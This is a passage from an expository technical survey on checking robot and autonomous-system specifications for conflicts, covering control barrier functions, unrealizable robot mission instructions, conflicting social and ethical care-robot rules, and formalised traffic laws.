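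In a second simulation, four drones had to stay in radio contact while one of them flew to a ship. In the difficult version of the task, the ordinary filter ran out of permitted commands after about 32 s from all 20 starting states. The new controller started intervening one to two seconds earlier and completed the task all 20 times.

### Proving barriers compatible

Barriers are compatible in a given state if at least one command satisfies all their inequalities. Ruling out a failure of the filter requires proving compatibility for every state the system can reach.

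If the walls in the example stood still, the inequalities would be u ≥ −h₁ and u ≤ h₂, and u = 0 would always satisfy both. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) uses this kind of argument to show that an input of zero satisfies all three barriers for a machine that shares control with a person.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for machines with an upper and a lower limit on each of several quantities. The barriers are compatible if the machine has one control for each quantity and can steer the quantities independently, and if each upper limit is above the matching lower one. The proof does not account for limits on the controls.

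Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, include such limits, but only for systems with linear equations of motion. They group barriers that restrict the same combination of controls. Each barrier in a group sets a lower or upper bound on that combination, as the two walls did for u. If the groups and the limits on the controls can be treated separately, a command that satisfies every barrier and limit exists exactly when the largest lower bound in each group is no greater than the smallest upper bound, counting the limits as bounds. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then check a whole region of states at once.

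In one example from Mousavi and colleagues, a barrier requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, but the machine can deliver only 2. They changed the numbers that play the role of α, which excluded the states from which the machine could not recover, and proved that a command exists in all the others. Their method also identifies conflicts that no increase in the last of these numbers can remove. In those cases, the designer has to change the barriers.

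A controller usually has a task as well as boundaries. In *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) check whether a command within the control limits can both respect a barrier and bring the system closer to its target. They give exact conditions for this and test their method on a model of a four-rotor drone. Without such a check, a conflict between the two requirements may be discovered only when the machine is already running.

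### When no command is permitted

A controller without a permitted command still has to do something. It can relax the inequalities, rank them or stop.

Suppose the closing walls are 1 mm apart and the point is in the middle. With α = 1, the inequalities require u ≥ 0.5 and u ≤ −0.5, so no command satisfies both. A controller that relaxes them chooses the command that violates them least, usually by adding a penalty for each violation. With equal penalties for both walls, it chooses u = 0, and the point touches both walls after 0.5 s. Relaxing the inequalities means the controller can always compute a command, but it no longer guarantees that the point will avoid either wall.

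A controller that ranks the inequalities fully satisfies the more important one. If the left wall ranks first, the point starts moving right at 0.5 mm/s and gradually speeds up. It never touches the left wall, but it hits the right one after 0.32 s, sooner than if it had stayed still. Someone also has to choose the ranking in advance, which is at least as hard for tissue as it is for traffic laws.

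Stopping works for the skull-base robot because its planes are fixed and its tool can stop almost at once. Stopping fails when tissue or another instrument moves towards the tool, and a drone flying at 20 m/s cannot stop at once. When no command satisfies all the inequalities, Yang and He's algorithm reports failure, and something else has to take over. Other filters always keep a backup path to a safe state ready, but they have to plan some way ahead at every step.

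## Robot instructions that no controller can carry out

In the closing walls and drone examples, the controller had no permitted commands left while the machine was already moving. For a robot that moves between rooms and chooses among a few actions, a program can often check in advance whether any controller could satisfy all the constraints. This is useful in homes and offices, where people may ask a robot for something impossible without realizing it.

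LTLMoP, an open-source toolkit for robot missions, accepts instructions in structured English, a limited set of sentence patterns such as "If you are sensing person then do not kitchen". It translates them into temporal logic, adds a map of which rooms are connected, and tries to construct a controller that satisfies both the instructions and the map, a process called synthesis. A controller built this way needs no separate proof that it satisfies them. When synthesis failed, however, users originally learned only that no controller existed. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe how to find the cause in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, based on work they began at Cornell University in 2011.

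### Two ways to be impossible

A robot in the hall that is told to visit the kitchen and never leave the hall will fail whatever happens around it. These instructions are unsatisfiable, meaning no run of the model satisfies them all.

Suppose instead that it has to reach a room and never pass through a closed door. If somebody opens the door, the robot can do both. But if somebody may keep the door closed, no controller can guarantee success. These instructions are unrealizable: whatever controller the robot has, the environment can behave in a way that makes it fail. (Strictly speaking, unsatisfiable instructions are also unrealizable, but Raman and Kress-Gazit use the word for instructions that some runs satisfy.)

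The owner of the first robot has to change the instructions, but the owner of the second might only need to ask people to leave the door open.

### A game against the environment

In LTLMoP, a task has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the robot meets its requirements". One such assumption might be that a person and a fire never appear at the same time. Both the assumptions and the requirements can include starting conditions, rules for every step and goals to reach repeatedly. Logicians call this form GR(1). It cannot express everything that temporal logic can, but synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. State explosion still limits the size of the model.

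Synthesis treats the task as a game. In each step, the environment sets the sensor readings within the assumptions, and the robot then chooses its actions and next room within its rules. The robot loses if it has no permitted move left (deadlock), or if it can keep moving forever but never reaches one of its goals again (livelock). It wins if it achieves all its goals again and again, or if the environment breaks an assumption.

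To detect deadlock, a program collects all states in which the environment can leave the robot without a permitted move. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the robot into that collection, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. If the collection includes a starting state, the environment can force the robot into deadlock.

In one of Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples, a robot in a six-room house must be in the porch in the step after a whistle sounds. The porch is connected only to the living room and the kitchen, so the robot has no permitted move if the whistle sounds while it is in the deck, the bedroom or the dining room. The second round adds no more rooms to these three, because from any of the others the robot can go to the porch and stay there. The task is therefore unrealizable if the robot starts in the bedroom, but not if it starts in the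 kitchen.

If the robot has no winning strategy, the environment has one, called a counterstrategy, which proves that no controller can carry out the instructions. A single losing run would not prove this, since a different controller might avoid it. *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2009) proposed using counterstrategies to explain unrealizable specifications, and Raman and Kress-Gazit later adapted the idea to robots.

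In their fire-fighting example, the robot starts on the deck of the same house and has to visit the porch repeatedly. It must not enter the kitchen when it senses a person, or the living room when it senses a fire. It never senses both at once. From the deck it can go through the kitchen, or through the bedroom and then the living room.

The counterstrategy is to block the kitchen by showing a person while the robot is on the deck. If the robot moves to the bedroom, the person disappears and a fire blocks the living room. If it goes back to the deck, the person returns. The robot can move between these two rooms forever without breaking a rule, but it never gets to the porch.

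The environment can block the robot only by reacting to what it does. If the robot knew all future sensor readings, it could always get through. It could wait on the deck for a step without a person and then take the kitchen route. If there were a person at every step, there would never be a fire, so the living room would be free. Checking the task against fixed sequences of events would therefore miss the problem.

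LTLMoP lets the user play the robot against the counterstrategy. The tool blacks out the forbidden rooms on the map, and after a few moves the user can see that the environment can keep the robot away from the porch.

### Finding the cause

The analysis runs in this order:

1. Try to construct a controller. If one exists but never does anything, warn the user. If none exists, compute the counterstrategies.
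2. Check whether the starting conditions contradict each other or the rules for the first step.
3. Check for deadlock. If every behaviour of the environment leads to it, the rules are unsatisfiable. If only some behaviours do, they are unrealizable.
4. Check whether each goal is possible by itself and together with the rules.
5. Add the goals one at a time and repeat the synthesis. When it first fails, the goal added last is the one that the robot cannot guarantee. If it is out of reach whatever the environment does, the task is unsatisfiable, and otherwise unrealizable.
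6. Apply similar tests to the assumptions.

According to Raman and Kress-Gazit, these steps classify every impossible set of robot instructions, although they can miss some flaws in the assumptions.

The analysis was tested on a robot that plays hide-and-seek. The robot counts until it hears a whistle, seeks the other player, and then switches roles. No controller can carry out its instructions, although they look reasonable, because the analysis found that the environment could force the robot to break one of them. If the robot's sensor reports that it has found the other player while it is still counting, one instruction tells it to start hiding, another tells it to keep counting until the whistle, and a third forbids it to do both. The instructions did not mention this case, presumably because nobody expected the robot to find a player before it started looking.

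### The smallest set of conflicting instructions

The analysis identified the goal at fault but highlighted all the rules, including irrelevant ones such as the rule in the fire-fighting example that the radio must stay off. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) narrowed the highlighted set to a minimal core, a set of instructions that is impossible to carry out under the given assumptions but becomes possible if the user removes any one of them.

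A program can find a core by removing the rules one at a time and repeating the synthesis. It leaves a rule out if the task is still impossible without it, and puts the rule back if the task becomes possible. In the fire-fighting example, removing the rule about people lets the robot go through the kitchen, and removing the rule about fire lets it go through the living room, so the program puts both rules back. Removing the radio rule changes nothing, so it stays out. The user sees the goal and the two rules that block it.

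This always produces a minimal core, but it needs one synthesis check per rule. A task can also have several cores. The order of removal determines which one the program finds, and a user who fixes that one may then run into another.

A satisfiability solver is often faster. Given the rules for a fixed number of steps, it returns a minimal set of contradictory conditions, which LTLMoP traces back to the user's sentences. Most calls took less than a millisecond, though in one example each call took about a minute.

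If the number of steps is too small, the solver can miss the rule that makes a task impossible. In one example, a robot has to travel along a corridor but may not enter one of its rooms while it senses a person. With eight steps or fewer, the solver identifies only the map as the cause, because the robot could not reach the goal in that many steps even without the rule about people. With nine or more, it finds that rule. Raman and Kress-Gazit usually used 15 steps and had no efficient way to calculate the right number. For some unrealizable tasks, including the fire-fighting one, they had to use the slower method.

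Their evidence consists of worked examples on small maps. They left a systematic comparison of the two methods on practical tasks to future work.

A core can also be turned into an explanation in ordinary language. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) connects the analysis to a system that takes instructions in natural language and tells the user why a task is impossible. Its example is a hospital robot whose instructions include "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", which conflict only if the person goes into the kitchen. If a user playing as the robot against the counterstrategy tries to follow the person there, the system refuses the move and shows "Avoid the kitchen" as the reason.

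### Dropping an instruction or adding a skill

The user can repair an impossible task by dropping an instruction from the core, the set of instructions that conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses the example of someone who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so dropping either one resolves the conflict, but dropping the shopping does not. The logic can list the options, but the user has to choose between dinner and the match. If there are several cores, the user has to drop at least one instruction from each.

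A robot that cannot carry out all of its instructions may be able to if it learns a new skill. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck et al.) describes a system that suggests additional skills when a task is infeasible. A suggested skill helps only if the robot can physically perform it.

### Assumptions that hide a risk

The third kind of repair is to add an assumption about the environment. Synthesis succeeded for the hide-and-seek task after Raman and Kress-Gazit added three sentences, one of which states that the robot will neither find the other player nor be found while it is counting.

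But the other player can still walk past while the robot is counting, and if the sensor reports her, the assumption is false. The task requires the robot to do what it should only if the assumptions hold, so any run that breaks an assumption satisfies the task, whatever the robot does. The robot still faces the conflict between counting and hiding, but the user no longer gets a warning.

Assuming that somebody opens the closed door again and again "repairs" the specification in the same way. The robot may then wait in front of the door, and if nobody ever comes, it waits forever without violating its specification. The assumption is reasonable for a door that opens automatically, but not for one that people often lock. Some tools derive the missing assumption from the counterstrategy. Such an assumption excludes the behaviour that defeats the robot, but someone still has to check that the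 real environment never behaves that way.

Contradictory assumptions make the result vacuous. In one test, Raman and Kress-Gazit assumed that the robot both hears and does not hear a whistle, and told it to visit the porch and never to be there. Synthesis still succeeded, but it returned a controller that does nothing. An assumption may also become contradictory only when the robot enters a certain room, in which case the robot can satisfy the specification by going there, whatever its goals.

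Weaker assumptions cover more situations, but they may make the task impossible again. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) gives an example in which an output must switch on again and again, but may do so only when signal a is present or signal b has lasted two steps. A controller exists if a keeps returning, or if at least one signal is present in every step. The paper's next assumption, that a or b keeps returning, is weaker and covers both cases, but no controller exists under it because b might never last two steps. The designer would have to relax the robot's task as well.

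### Repairs proposed by a language model

When an assumption fails while the robot is working, the robot needs a new controller quickly. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose new skills and synthesis to check them. In one example, a robot carries cups between two tables and must not take an empty cup to the area by the second table. The specification assumes that a cup can become empty only while it stands on a table. When a cup becomes empty on the way, the robot needs a new skill for turning back.

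The program adds the proposed skill to the specification, relaxes the broken assumption to allow what has just happened, and checks whether a controller now exists. If none exists, the program uses the counterstrategy to generate feedback, for example that the new skill would drive the robot into a traffic cone. The language model can then try again, up to a total of five attempts.

Meng and colleagues tested this on 12 broken assumptions, with three runs each, using OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. The full method succeeded in 35 of 36 runs (97.22 per cent). The success rate fell to 72.22 per cent without the feedback and to 55.56 per cent without a plain-language description of the robot and its surroundings. In the smallest workspace, the new method took 92 s on average and an older method without a language model took 144 s. The older method never finished within the 3,000 s limit in the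 three larger workspaces.

A bad suggestion from the language model cannot pass the synthesis check. However, the check relies on the skill's description and does not test whether the robot can perform the skill. The repaired controller is also guaranteed to work only until another assumption fails.

### Instructions translated by a language model

Language models can also translate a user's request into temporal logic, but synthesis offers less protection here. *VerifyLLM* (2025) gives a simplified example in which "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes "eventually heat water, and eventually add tea, and eventually serve". A tool then checks the syntax and returns any errors to the model for correction, up to three times. This formula has no syntax errors, but it would allow the robot to serve the tea before heating the water.

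Feedback can help with errors that a tool can detect. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) measured this for software specifications, not robots. Several of Anthropic's Claude models wrote specifications, and a tool compared them with 28 excerpts from recorded program runs. Each model then saw the excerpts that did not match and had one chance to correct its specification. Fable corrected all its errors and Opus also used the feedback, but Haiku could not use it. Sonnet's results varied between runs. The repaired specifications also matched excerpts that the models had not seen.

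That comparison relied on recordings of correct behaviour, which a new request to a robot usually lacks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) points out that once a solver accepts a specification, the solver's output no longer shows whether the language model left out a constraint. An omission can even make an impossible task look possible. If the model drops "Avoid the kitchen" from the earlier example, synthesis produces a controller that follows the user into the kitchen.

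*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates spoken-style instructions into temporal logic and builds the robot's behaviour from it. Its guarantee depends on an accurate translation, a correct match between words and objects, and an accurate model of the robot's actions. A person can inspect the formula and a map of the objects it refers to before the robot starts, so she may notice a missing instruction.

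## Social and ethical rules for a care robot: rules that contradict each other

The impossible instructions for the hide-and-seek and fire-fighting robots came from a single author, but a care robot may get its rules from several people, such as a lawyer concerned with privacy and a doctor concerned with falls. Each can write sensible rules that contradict someone else's.

Researchers call these SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a nursing home. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, it should leave them closed and tell her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. The example comes from a method for writing such rules (Townsend and colleagues, 2022). A group starts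 with general principles, lists what the robot can sense and do, drafts a rule, and revises it until it no longer conflicts with other norms or with the robot's abilities.

To check such rules by computer, people write them in a restricted language close to English, with the pattern "when this happens, do that within this time, unless…". An event, such as a request, triggers a rule. The rule's exceptions depend on measures, which are values the robot can read at any moment, such as whether the user is undressed. The tools compare the rules with one another, whereas LTLMoP looks for unrealizable instructions by trying to construct a controller.

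### Five faults in a set of rules

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define five faults that a set of rules can have.

Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, and another requires it to leave them closed for 40 minutes after any request. Whenever a dressed user asks, the robot will break one of the two rules. This is a vacuous conflict, because the robot can keep all the rules only if the triggering situation never occurs. Checking that at least one run satisfies all the rules would not reveal the problem. Any set of when–then rules passes that check, because a run in which nothing happens breaks none of them.

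In a situational conflict, only some of the situations that trigger a rule lead to a violation. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and must not open them for 30 minutes after the user asks for privacy. It calls for support at 12:00, and the user asks for privacy at 12:10. If the robot has not opened the curtains by then, a violation is unavoidable, because it must open them by 12:40 but must not open them until after 12:40. If the user had asked at 12:05, the robot could have opened them between 12:35 and 12:40. The conflict therefore depends on the context, here the order and timing of the two events. A rule has a vacuous conflict exactly when every situation that triggers it leads to a conflict.

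A rule is redundant if the other rules already imply it. Suppose the robot must give a signal as soon as a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. But if somebody later extends the 20 minutes to 40 and forgets the 30-minute rule, the robot will still have to open the curtains within 30 minutes of the request.

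The rules are over-restrictive if they make it impossible for the robot to do something it is meant to do. Suppose the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never stay for the 30 minutes its designers wanted.

The rules are insufficient if the robot can follow all of them and still cause harm. For example, a rule that requires the robot to open the curtains "unless the user is undressed" may not specify what it should do when she is undressed, so the robot could open them and expose her without breaking the rule.

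### From rules to a solver's question

Feng and colleagues' method, N-Check, translates the rules into first-order logic, which can make claims about every object of some kind or about the existence of one. The objects here are mostly occurrences of events, each with a time. For the vacuous conflict above, the solver receives three formulas, with times in minutes:

- For every request at a time t when the user is dressed, there is an opening between t and t + 30.
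- For every request at a time t, there is no opening between t and t + 40.
- There is a request when the user is dressed.

The last formula excludes the runs in which nobody asks. The solver gives the request a time, t₁. The first formula requires an opening at some time t₂ that is at most t₁ + 30, but the second rules out any opening at that time. The formulas therefore have no solution, which proves that every run with such a request breaks a rule. Unlike the solver in LTLMoP, this one does not need the number of steps to be fixed in advance.

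The other faults require different questions:

| Fault | What the solver looks for | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A run that triggers the rule and keeps all rules | There is none |
| Redundancy | A run that breaks the rule but keeps all others | There is none |
| Over-restrictiveness | A run that achieves the purpose and keeps all rules | There is none |
| Insufficiency | A run that contains the harm and keeps all rules | There is one |
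| Situational conflict | A course of events so far that breaks no rule but leaves a newly triggered rule blocked | There is one |

Situational conflicts are the hardest to detect because the solver has to find a situation from which every possible continuation breaks a rule. N-Check simplifies this by looking for a moment when a rule applies but another duty already in force blocks the required response. In the example, this happens at 12:10, when the duty to open the curtains and the duty to leave them closed block each other.

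This simplification misses some conflicts. Suppose a user asks the robot to open the curtains between 20 and 30 minutes from now and to start washing her within 20 minutes. Once the washing starts, the curtains must stay closed for 30 minutes, so whenever the robot starts, they must stay closed for the whole period in which it should open them. But the washing has not started when the user makes the request, so no duty in force at that moment blocks the opening. Feng and colleagues call such cases transitive conflicts and leave them to future work. They call the method sound, meaning that every situational conflict N-Check reports is real, but there may still be a conflict when it reports none.

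### A smoke alarm and a refused emergency call

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict with more serious consequences. One rule requires an assistive robot to call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm. Another rule, for when a person is lying on the floor, forbids the robot from calling if she does not consent.

Each rule works well on its own. If there is smoke and nobody is on the floor, the robot calls. If someone has fallen and refuses help, the robot respects her decision. The rules conflict if the alarm sounds while she is on the floor refusing help and her refusal blocks the call for at least the next 300 seconds. Calling would then break the rule about consent, and waiting would break the rule about smoke.

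The group can repair this by letting the smoke alarm override the refusal, since a fire endangers other people too. It could also let the refusal stand and have the robot alert a member of staff. Either way, the group has to repeat the check, because a new exception may clash with another rule. It should also consider an unconscious person, who has not consented either. If the rule depends only on consent, the robot would treat her as if she had refused.

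### Turning a proof into an explanation

A lawyer who has written one of these rules will not want to read a proof in first-order logic, so N-Check's tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, shows only the rules needed for the proof. The solver records which earlier steps it used for each new one, and the tool follows these records from the final contradiction back to the original rules. Within each rule, the tool highlights the events, conditions and time limits that contributed to the contradiction.

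Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 10 minutes of a request, and another requires it to do so within 20 minutes if the request comes during the day. The second rule is redundant. The proof uses the request, the opening and the two time limits but not the condition "during the day", so the tool does not highlight that condition. The reader can therefore see that the rule would still be redundant if "day" were changed to "night".

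When the rules are insufficient, the solver finds a run that contains the harm, so there is no contradiction to explain. The tool displays this run as a short timeline, for example a request at time 0 and an opening at time 0 with the user undressed. For a situational conflict, the tool combines the two forms. It first finds a situation in which the conflict occurs, then adds this situation to the rules as a fact and runs the solver again. The second run produces a proof of contradiction, which shows which parts of which rules cause the conflict.

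### What the experts found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on nine case studies, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in total, between 15 and 39 for each system, and reviewed them by hand before using N-Check.

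The tool took less than 50 seconds per case study on a laptop. Larger rule sets could take much longer. Troquard and colleagues proved that, even for rules without time limits, deciding whether a duty follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The experts then judged whether each reported fault was real:

| Fault | Real | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
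| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 real faults, although Feng and colleagues' abstract gives 62. The difference would disappear if the 38 cases of insufficiency included the six spurious ones. (Kolyakov and colleagues later gave a total of only 40 for 233 rules, without explaining the difference.)

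The situational conflicts would have been difficult to find by reading the rules. Each involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in the system, so the rules clashed only in narrow circumstances. Eight of the 20 situational conflicts were in the rules for the driver-monitoring system.

The spurious cases arose because the experts had described some harms too generally. Other cases required a long discussion, for example about whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. To repair the real faults, the experts added a rule in 60 per cent of cases and refined an existing one in 23 per cent. They rarely deleted or merged rules.

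The experts who wrote and judged the rules also co-authored the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method, but an independent group might have found the explanations less clear. The study also had no comparison group that looked for the same faults without the tool. The experts said that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least 10 hours of manual review.

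Kolyakov and colleagues tried to shorten the explanations. The first version of the tool listed every measure at every moment, while the new one lists only those that appear in the conflicting rules. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each repaired faults with both versions. On average, they needed about 43 per cent less time with the new version for a situational conflict and 52 per cent less for an insufficient rule set.

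This is weak evidence because only four people took part. The doctor, using the old version, repaired one conflict faster than either of the two people who used the new version on it. The new version also completed words as people typed, which accounts for part of the time saved. For insufficient rules, it listed the existing rules that mentioned the same events, which helped when there were three but was of little use when there were nine. The tool does not yet suggest repairs.

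### Conflicts that depend on what the words mean

A solver treats event names as labels without meaning. Suppose a robot with a low battery must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning. Most people would notice the clash, but the solver treats these as unrelated events that can happen at the same time.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to supply such missing knowledge. The model proposes relations, such as "these two events cannot happen at the same moment", but does not write or repair rules. A program removes proposals that contradict each other, and people decide which of the rest to accept.

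For the same nine case studies, the model generated 103 candidate relations. A majority of four experts (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist) accepted 53 of them, including 19 of 27 for the tree-disease drone but only 6 of 25 for a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Reviewing the candidates took between 4 and 30 minutes per case study. This review is necessary because a false relation can make compatible rules appear to conflict.

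The accepted relations revealed 13 new faults, all of which the reviewers considered real. Seven were redundancies and six were vacuous conflicts. N-Check had proved that these case studies contained no vacuous conflicts, but its proof assumed that all events were unrelated. Five of the six vacuous conflicts were in the rules for DAISY, a robot that assesses patients in an emergency department. One rule requires the robot to examine a patient's state when it meets her. If it cannot meet and examine her in the same instant, it breaks the rule at every meeting. Allowing it 10 minutes for the examination would solve the problem.

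In a second experiment, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules without automatic checks for Casper, a robot for people with dementia. A later analysis found 22 vacuous conflicts, 2 situational conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist used the complete method for the same robot and wrote 26 rules. By the end, they had removed every fault the tool could find, but the complete method took at least twice as long. The experiment does not show how much of the difference is due to the tool, because the two pairs had different professions and the second pair wrote far fewer rules.

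### What "unless" means

"Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" seems to imply that the robot should leave them closed if she is undressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that listeners infer this, but that it is not part of the sentence's meaning. They compare the sentence with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", to which a speaker can add "but if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradiction. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens if B is true.

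The reading determines which faults a tool reports. On Quine's reading, the short curtain rule is insufficient because it allows the robot to open the curtains when the user is undressed. On the stricter reading, the rule forbids this, so it conflicts with any rule that requires the robot to open the curtains for a highly distressed user. The full nursing-home rule avoids both problems by adding "in which case" and stating what the robot should do each time.

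In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) argue that Quine's reading, which makes "A unless B" equivalent to "A or B", leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. They prefer a list of cases: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, leave them closed; otherwise, open them. After a request, this always leads to the same decision about the curtains as Troquard and colleagues' version. Troquard and colleagues translate "unless … in which case …" as a single unit, in which the order of the exceptions does matter.

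### Degrees of dress and distress

Assadi and Inverardi also object that being dressed or distressed is a matter of degree. They propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In their example, the user assigns a value to each kind of clothing, such as 1 for a dress, 0.5 for trousers, 0.4 for a T-shirt and 0.1 for socks. She counts as dressed if the total is at least 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers give 0.9, which is enough, while a T-shirt and socks give only 0.5. A second pair of socks adds nothing. For distress, the robot would combine heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, taking the user's age into account.

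This lets users with different ideas of modesty set different values. The checks for conflicts are still needed, because the robot has to decide whether to open the curtains, and the proposal turns the total into a yes or no by comparing it with 0.8. The rule language also accepts numerical measures, so a group could write the threshold into a rule and check it with the existing tools. But logic cannot determine whether 0.8 is the right threshold, or whether a fast heartbeat comes from distress or exercise.

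### Consistent rules can still be bad rules

A set of rules can pass every check and still be wrong. If a care robot's only rule were to ignore anyone who falls, there would be no other rule for it to conflict with. The tool would report the rule as insufficient only if someone had described an unattended fall as a harm, and as over-restrictive only if someone had listed helping after a fall as one of the robot's purposes.

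In Feng and colleagues' evaluation, describing harms made the experts look for missing rules, so this limitation was less serious than it sounds. Insufficiency was the most common fault and occurred in all nine case studies. But the tool could test only the harms the experts had thought of. Feng and colleagues list by profession the eight people who worked on the rules, and none is listed as a patient or a care-home resident. Troquard and colleagues, whose method turns the rules into logic that a robot can use directly, still consider an ethical review of the whole system essential.

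## Traffic laws that conflict

When a tool finds a conflict in a care robot's rules, the people who wrote them can change them, but engineers cannot change the traffic code. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a consensus in the car industry and among traffic authorities that autonomous vehicles must follow the same laws as human drivers. Legislators wrote these laws for people who can use their judgement, so somebody has to decide exactly what the laws mean before a program can check them for conflicts.

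### What the law leaves open

German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance". Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, report that one research group worked with legal experts to turn this into a number. The group used court decisions and a German rule of thumb, which sets the distance in metres at half the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h the rule gives 54 m, about half the following distance that the worst-case formula gave in the example at that speed. Other researchers take such thresholds from recordings of how people drive.

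Many exceptions are missing from the text of the law. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) lists 20 rules from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. One allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", without defining those cases. Others forbid crossing it to get past a car that is waiting to turn left, or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence.

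At a four-way stop, a car that never edges forward may wait indefinitely, because human drivers expect some assertiveness. But Manas and colleagues point out that edging forward too early can be a traffic violation.

### Translating a stop sign

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code applies to junctions with a stop sign and a solid white line across the road. Drivers must stop behind the line, then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, give a translation into temporal logic from Alves's earlier work. In words, it reads:

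stop sign → always (stopped until (gap and (gap until enters)))

The translator has to make several choices, and some of them change the rule.

- **The trigger.** The formula mentions the sign but not the white line.
- **"Stopped".** The formula does not specify where. A car could stop in a queue 30 m back and then drive straight over the line.
- **"Gap".** This is simply true or false. Schwammberger and Alves developed a spatial logic that can describe free space on the junction, but someone still has to decide how much space is safe.
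- **The first "until".** If there is already a gap when the car arrives, "stopped until gap" is true at once, so the car may drive through without stopping. The Highway Code does not allow this.
- **An endless wait.** As with the light that never turns green, a car that waits for a gap that never comes breaks the formula, although it obeys the law.
- **"Always".** The requirement applies again at every later moment, so a car that enters the junction once and never returns breaks the formula too.

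Two shorter constraints would avoid most of these problems:

always (arrives → (does not enter until stopped at the line))

always (enters → gap)

Here "until" has a weaker meaning that does not require the car to ever stop, so a car that turns round before the junction breaks no rule. "Gap" still needs a definition.

Once a traffic rule is written as a formula, a program can check a planned manoeuvre against it before the car moves. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, did this for rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They describe a manoeuvre by the car's position relative to other vehicles. For example, a car that is first behind another vehicle, then to its right and then in front of it has overtaken on the right. Engineers can use the same formulas to judge simulated drives.

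### Translation by language models

According to Manas and colleagues, most research has covered only parts of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic traffic signals. They say it is "daunting" to encode the full code of even one jurisdiction and keep it up to date.

Language models could speed this up. They are now the most common way to translate ordinary language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). For traffic rules, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) gives an accuracy of 72.91 per cent for TR2MTL, a 2024 system that used GPT-4.

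Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, translate the 20 German rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. With their new prompt, the model first identified who may or may not do what, then described the traffic scene, including facts implicit in the rule, and finally wrote the code. It translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 when given the plain rule and 19 worked examples. The two methods differed on only five rules, with the new prompt correct on four of them, so the test is too small to show that the new prompt is better.

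Given the plain text, the model mistranslated a lane for traffic going straight on or turning left as one for traffic doing both. No method captured the rule against starting to overtake when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, and the model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions.

Even a correct translation may be of little use to a car. The evaluators accepted a translation of the rule about "exceptional cases", but it is as vague as the original. The model also wrote conditions such as "safe distance" without a number and did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

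### Rules as state machines with clocks

The Digital Highway Code is a proposed machine-readable version of traffic law. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) represents each rule as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks.

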